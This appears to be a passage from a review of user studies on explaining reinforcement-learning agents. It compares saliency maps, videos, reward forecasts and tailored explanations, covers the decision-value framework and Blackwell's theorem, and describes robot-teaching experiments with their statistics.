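|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat power pills and ghosts (30) | 27 |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | Survive (33) | 21 |
| Survive | Eat power pills and ghosts (33) | 27 |
| Lose a life | Eat dots (37) | 16 |

Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what people consider important for a goal and what the network relies on. A map helps only if the two match. If an agent that is trying to die attends to the corridor around Pacman, the map may highlight the dots there, and a person will reasonably conclude that the agent wants to eat them.

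Even without such a mismatch, a heat map that highlights a ghost doesn't show whether the agent flees from ghosts or seeks them out. One participant also said the heat map was hard to interpret "without movement or the wider context".

The evidence that the maps actively mislead people is limited, however. If everyone had guessed, the correct answer would have failed to be the most popular for any of the four goals about a third of the time, and the top two answers for the dot eater are three votes apart. Only the result for the lose-a-life agent is hard to attribute to chance. For the other goals, the safer conclusion is that people learned almost nothing from the maps.

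### Confidence and accuracy

After each answer, people rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table groups the two lowest ratings together and the two highest together, and gives the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Reward forecast | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
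| Next move | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video. With the next-move sentence, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. The decline is small enough to be chance, but confident people showed no sign of knowing more. More than half of the answers based on that sentence were confident, and almost three quarters of those were wrong.

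People also gave each type of explanation overall ratings for confidence, ease and understanding. The reward forecast came last in all three, despite ranking second in accuracy. The next-move sentence scored 3.50 out of 5 for how well it helped people understand the agent's goal, close to the video's 3.56, though people who saw it named the goal with near-chance accuracy. They probably understood the sentence itself and mistook this for understanding the agent.

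People's average confidence across all 16 questions had a correlation of only 0.159 with their accuracy. A developer therefore could not reliably tell who understood the agent by asking people how confident they were.

### Earlier evidence that ratings mislead

Users' satisfaction had also predicted their accuracy poorly in the 2022 and 2023 experiments on preferences. Similarly, in the Pacman experiment in *GANterfactual-RL*, people who saw altered game images scored 1.65 out of 3 at picking the object that mattered most to each agent, against 0.80 for people with no explanation (p = .001), but they were no more satisfied. People who saw images from an older method also scored higher than the group with no explanation, at 1.18, but were significantly less satisfied (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5).

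Research on other AI systems shows that people's preferences for explanations can change with the task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. It explained its answers with photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were equally accurate with both explanations (64%), and 62% preferred the photographs.

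In another experiment, people judged the meals themselves, with advice from the AI. This time, 63% of the 65 people who saw explanations preferred the list of ingredients, and they also trusted it more. But the list left them more likely to follow bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the photographs (p = .01).

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the experiments gave different results because people who predict an AI's answer must put effort into studying the explanation, while people making their own decision can skip it. Goal identification also requires people to study the explanation, so its results may not apply to a developer who is busy with something else.

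Silva, Schrum and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran a larger comparison of explanation types in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They gave 286 people multiple-choice questions about short stories, with suggestions from a virtual assistant that was sometimes wrong. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation, and an eighth saw none. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Participants then rated the explanations on a 30-item questionnaire.

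On average, participants rated explanations of how the story would have to change for another answer to be correct at 177 points, and tables of probabilities at 145 (p < .001). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all 286 participants, the correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.15, which is statistically significant (p = .01) but means that ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Ratings correlated much more strongly with trust (0.56). A questionnaire of this type may therefore be a better measure of whether people will trust a system than of whether they will use it well.

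Based on such findings, Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them, which they call *actionability*. They add that ratings can depend on who the participants are and how the questions are worded, which makes results hard to reproduce. They would still collect ratings as a supplement, since people may not use an explanation they dislike.

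Many researchers do not test their explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (22%). User studies that ask questions with a known right answer are rarer still.

### Limits of the 2025 study

Four questions per explanation are too few to measure how well any one person understood it, because the only possible scores are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The researchers would now show each person three explanations, ask ten or twelve questions about each, and add attention checks. The average time per question fell from more than 30 seconds at the start to about 15 at the end, and people who took longer overall tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.325), so some low scores may reflect haste. Several participants also said the instructions or explanations had confused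 them.

The agents also sometimes made moves that did not serve their goals, while the answer key came from their reward functions. If the survival agent ran into ghosts, an accurate explanation of its behaviour could lead users to an answer that the key marked wrong. Septon and colleagues had reduced this risk in Pacman by observing each agent's preferences before writing the key.

The participants came from the general public, although the test simulates developers' work. The 39 people who had studied or worked with AI were no more accurate than the rest (33.0% against 36.2%), but few of them may have known much about reinforcement learning. A specialist might find the reward forecast much easier to read.

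The comparison also favoured the video and the forecast. Towers and colleagues had developed both, and they compared them with two explanations that cover only the next move. A question about an agent's long-term goal suits explanations that extend further ahead.

The study did not include reward bars, which split Q-values by type of reward, so it cannot show whether the video would have worked better than they did. They would have been difficult to include because the dot eater received only one type of reward, and a single bar labelled "dots" would have revealed its goal. A fair comparison would need agents that all receive the same types of reward in different proportions, as in the 2022 Pacman experiment, so that people have to read the heights of the bars and not just their labels.

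## Matching the explanation to the task and the person, 2020–2026

Towers and colleagues asked people about an agent's long-term goal, a question that suited a video better than a sentence about the next move. A different question might have favored the sentence. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, so its value depends on the task. To calculate that value, a researcher has to state which actions the person can choose from, which unknown fact determines the right choice, and how many points each outcome earns.

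### What an explanation is worth for one decision

Suppose someone whose kitchen often has spills is deciding whether to buy a cleaning robot. Of the robots on sale, 60% prioritize spills and 40% prioritize crumbs. Buying a robot that prioritizes spills or rejecting one that prioritizes crumbs earns 1 point, and a mistake earns nothing.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows only the 60% figure, and so always buys | 0.60 |
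| People who watch the robot, without an explanation | 0.70 |
| People who watch the robot and see reward bars | 0.80 |
| An ideal user with all the available data | 0.95 |

The ideal user knows exactly how the data relate to the robot's preference and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the data, here 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.
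- The *human-complementary value* is the part that people miss without help, here 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.
- The *behavioural value* is the improvement in people's actual decisions, here 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

The bars in this example supply 40% of what people were missing. If people already scored 0.93 without help, no explanation could add more than 0.02, and an experiment that found no benefit would reveal little about the explanation. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend first testing people without explanations.

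They applied these quantities to two earlier experiments in which an AI advised people about text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, leaving plenty of room to improve. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with heat maps of the words that influenced the AI, by 8 with examples of similar reviews, and by 7 with heat maps that highlighted random words. Much of the gain from the real heat maps may therefore not have come from the information in the highlights.

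In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. One group saw an *adaptive* explanation, which switched between explaining the AI's preferred answer and explaining both possible answers. Its effect on accuracy was +1 point for books and −1 for beers, the same as for an explanation that always covered the preferred answer. This experiment tested tailoring directly, but its results are weak evidence against tailoring. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions had not already captured, so no version could add much.

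The third demonstration was an alignment audit, a check for unwanted effects of a model's training. The researchers trained two neural networks, one with toxic comments in its data and one without. The language model Qwen3-14B, standing in for human judges, had to identify which network had been trained on the toxic comments from the networks' most important internal features. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into parts that may be easier to interpret.

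An ideal user's score stopped improving after three features. The stand-in's accuracy rose by 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4 points with one to five features, respectively. It evidently had not used all the information in the first three, and seeing more features still helped. No people took part, so it is unknown whether they would respond the same way.

### Blackwell's theorem

Two explanations often cannot be ranked unless the decision is specified. The statistician David Blackwell showed why in the early 1950s. For an ideal user, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision only if the other is a degraded version of it, meaning one that somebody could produce from the better source alone by leaving things out, blurring them or adding random errors. For example, a chart rounded to whole numbers is a degraded version of the exact chart.

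Guo and colleagues do not discuss reward bars or videos of agents, so applying the theorem to these explanations is an inference. Nobody could reconstruct the video from the bars, because very different drives can have the same expected rewards. Nobody could reconstruct the bars from the video either, because it does not show what the car expected from the actions it rejected. Since neither is a degraded version of the other, the theorem implies that each must be better for some decision.

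Suppose half of all cars put speed first and half put lane changes first. Separately, half keep their distance from other cars and half follow closely. The bars reveal a car's priority and the video reveals its following distance:

| Decision | Correct with bars | Correct with video | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this car put speed first? | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Does this car keep its distance? | 50% | 100% | 100% |

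An ideal user should always get both the bars and the video, because they can ignore extra information without effort, but real people have limited attention. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the group with both displays ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined. A degraded version can even be the better choice. Grouped rewards contain less information than the full list, yet they reduced workload when the list was long. Someone who cannot read a bar chart may also do better with the video on both questions. The theorem therefore rules out a single best choice between bars and video for ideal users, but it doesn't show which one real users need.

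Guo and colleagues use the theorem to show that an ideal user gains nothing from an explanation computed only from the input and output the user already has. When such an explanation helps people, it is because they cannot extract everything from the raw data. A chart that summarizes a thousand drives might help because reading it takes less effort than watching them all. Reward bars can also add information, because they draw on the agent's internal Q-values, which a viewer would not otherwise see.

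The theorem covers every possible decision, but for a yes-or-no fact, researchers only need to test decisions with a single threshold. For example, one buyer might reject a robot if there is a 10% chance that it neglects spills, while another might reject it only at 60%. If one explanation is at least as good as another at every such threshold, it is at least as good for every decision that depends on that fact.

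### Starting from what the user needs to know

Designers rarely have the probabilities and scores that this calculation requires. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, offer a less mathematical method, which they first proposed in 2020. They draw on research on pilots and other operators, where *situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next.

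The designer lists the user's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires at all three levels. Only then does the designer choose an explanation. In the researchers' example, an engineer and a scientist supervise the same rover on another planet:

| Level | Engineer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive: what is the rover doing? | Battery level and next stop | Next science task and the type of rock it has identified |
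| Understand: why? | Energy needed for the planned route | Features, such as colour, that led it to identify the rock |
| Predict: what next, or what if? | Battery left after each possible task | How it would classify the rock in different light |

To check the result, researchers freeze a simulation at random moments and ask questions at each level. They might ask the engineer how much charge the battery has, then how much energy the rover needs to reach the next stop, and then whether it can get there and still complete its task.

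In this scheme, information about an agent's rewards helps people understand the agent, while HIGHLIGHTS clips help them predict what it will do. Sanneman and Shah warn that explanations meant to help people understand an agent do not necessarily enable them to predict its behaviour, which fits the results for reward bars in the tank game.

Some experiments have used the framework's tests. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used three multiple-choice questions per level and found that explanations can improve situation awareness (p < .05). *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports a version of the tests in which 100 people answered questions about replays of a car's trips on public roads in Las Vegas.

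The framework is most useful for choosing what information to include. A designer can use it to tell that the scientist does not need the battery figures, but not whether the engineer should see them as a number, a chart or a map. It also covers only what the designer lists. If nobody lists "what the robot does when crumbs and spills compete", no question will test it.

### Systems that select the explanation

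Other researchers have automated part of the choice. Saulières cites work by Soni and colleagues that chooses explanations by type of user. Such a system might show a specialist the full chart and a novice a short clip, but it would have to identify the user's type correctly.

Instead of sorting users, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort their questions. They study teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Their program runs the team many times and records which tasks always come before others. It then answers three types of question:

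- **When do these agents do this task?** The program finds the smallest set of conditions that separates the moments when they do it from the rest. It might answer that robots 2 and 4 must wait until the fire is out, and may also need the debris to be gone. "May" marks tasks whose order the records leave unclear.
- **Why don't they do it now?** The program compares the user's situation with successful runs and names what is missing.
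- **What do they do next?** The program lists the tasks that follow, and those that may follow.

In a study of a simulated search-and-rescue mission, 21 people each used these answers and a baseline. The baseline produced an answer for each agent separately, merged the answers and left out the uncertain conditions. Participants answered two questions of each type with each version.

| Question | Average gain over the baseline, in standard deviations |
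|---|---|
| When | 2.16 |
| Why not | 2.96 |
| What | 2.69 |

All three gains were significant (p ≤ .01) and very large. "Why not" was the strictest test, because participants had to apply an explanation of one map to another. But the gains may have come from more accurate content, since the baseline omitted relevant conditions. No participant received an answer of the wrong type or a general summary of the team, so the study does not show that matching the answer to the question caused the gains.

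Conversational systems let people ask questions in their own words. Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent uses several language models to interpret a question, pick an explanation method and present the result. A user can ask which inputs mattered, what outcome the agent expects, or what would happen if it behaved differently. In tests on a simulated system of four water tanks, it accurately matched questions to suitable methods, but this result does not show what users learn from the explanations. To ask what would happen if the agent behaved differently, users have to specify the alternative behaviour themselves, which is hard if they do not yet know which alternatives would be informative.

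Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, use a language model to generate explanations from an agent's observed states and actions, and users can ask follow-up questions. These explanations were as helpful as a human expert's. However, a language model that sees only behaviour has to infer the agent's preferences, as a person watching a video does, and it may state a wrong inference convincingly.

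### Helping people teach a robot

An explanation can also help someone change an agent's preferences. In the robot-arm experiment in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people taught the arm to carry a mug by guiding it by hand. The arm had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The first demonstrations left one of these goals unclear.

A message that named the unclear goal improved the learned reward function slightly, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best trajectories. The reward function got slightly worse when people received no guidance (−0.018) or first watched the robot act on what it had learned (−0.016). The message did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001 for both).

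Part of the advantage came from the learning program, which gave the named goal extra weight in demonstrations that followed a message. When the researchers used the same weighting for all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The message still directed people's attention, since most of those who received it reported emphasizing the right goal, while those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

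Five participants preferred the message, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers conclude that no single format works for all users. But the split doesn't show that the people who preferred watching the robot taught it better that way.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, reported an easier way to teach a robot, in which it shows two possible trajectories and the person picks the better one. The program can start from everything it inferred from the earlier demonstrations or discard its estimates for the goals those demonstrations left unclear. Another 12 people tried both versions, each with and without a message naming the unclear goal, and answered 10 questions for each of two tasks.

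| Measure | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Quality of the learned reward function | Better (p < .001) |
| Ease of answering | Easier (p = .002) |
| Understanding the purpose of the questions | Better (p = .026) |
| Workload | Lower (p = .002) |
| Feeling able to express what the robot needed to learn | No significant difference (p = .113) |
| Ranking of the four versions | No significant difference (p = .231) |

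The message helped more when the program had also discarded its unreliable estimates (p = .002). It also reduced workload when people answered questions, which it had not done when people moved the arm by hand. Merker and colleagues compared the two groups and found that answering questions was much less physically demanding. Physical effort may have hidden any mental savings in the earlier task. If so, the benefit of the same kind of explanation depends on what people have to do with it.

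With the ordinary starting estimate, a simulated teacher who followed the message ended up with a worse reward function than one who received no message. The teacher who followed it compared trajectories only on the named goal, so its answers contained no information about how that goal compared with the others.

The program also requires the squares of the weights to add up to no more than 1. Suppose the right weights are 0.6 for distance from the laptop and 0.8 for keeping the mug upright. If answers about the laptop alone push its weight up to 0.95, the weight for keeping the mug upright can be at most √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. The robot would then spill coffee to stay away from the laptop.

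Real people may not follow the message so literally, and they answered only 10 questions per task. But one participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named goal over the others. The message was always correct in the experiment, whereas a program in normal use could name the wrong goal.

### Does tailoring beat a good fixed explanation?

None of these studies shows that matching the explanation to the task or the person works better than giving everyone the same one. The adaptive explanation in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis did no better than a fixed one. Boggess and colleagues compared two ways of answering the same questions, and Kim and colleagues tested whether their system picked suitable methods. Merker and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of message and compared it with no message. Sanneman and colleagues did not test their procedure for fitting detail to a user's workload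 against one well-chosen level of detail for everyone.

A convincing test of matching explanations to users would need to compare it with giving everyone the best single explanation. Suppose half the users are specialists, who answer 80% of questions correctly with a chart and 60% with a video, and half are novices, who answer 50% correctly with the chart and 60% with the video. Showing everyone the chart gives an average of 65%, and perfect matching gives 70%. If the system misidentifies a share *e* of users in each group, the average is 70 − 15*e*, so matching beats the chart only if the system misidentifies fewer than a third of users. The gain is at most 5 points, and an experiment with 30 people per group would probably be too small to detect it.

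The variation between decisions and between people in Anderson and colleagues' experiment cannot settle the question either, since some of it is due to chance. Suppose two explanations are equally good and everyone has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. If each person answers four questions with each explanation, and a researcher then picks each person's higher score, the picked scores will average 64%. To avoid this, researchers have to use one set of answers to choose the explanation and another to measure its benefit.

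There are practical reasons to prefer a fixed default until someone runs such an experiment:

- **Cost.** Testing four explanations on three types of user with 30 people per combination takes 360 people, compared with 120 for testing each explanation on a single mixed group. A tailored system also needs a reliable way to recognize the user or the task.
- **Learning.** Reward bars are easy to misread until someone learns that they show expected future totals. A person who has learned this can read the bars for the next agent, but a system that keeps changing formats makes people start again.
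- **Comparison.** A buyer who sees a video of one robot and a chart of another cannot tell whether the robots differ or only the displays. Two colleagues who see different explanations of the same robot have a similar problem.

Letting users choose an explanation is the easiest way to tailor it to them, but Amitai and colleagues found that the explanation people like best may not be the one that helps them most.

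The case for a default is weaker when users need different facts. A single screen about batteries would serve both the rover's engineer and its scientist badly. A designer can still give them the same layout and the same way of asking for detail, and change only the content. The designer then needs to know each person's job, which is easier to find out than which format suits their way of thinking.
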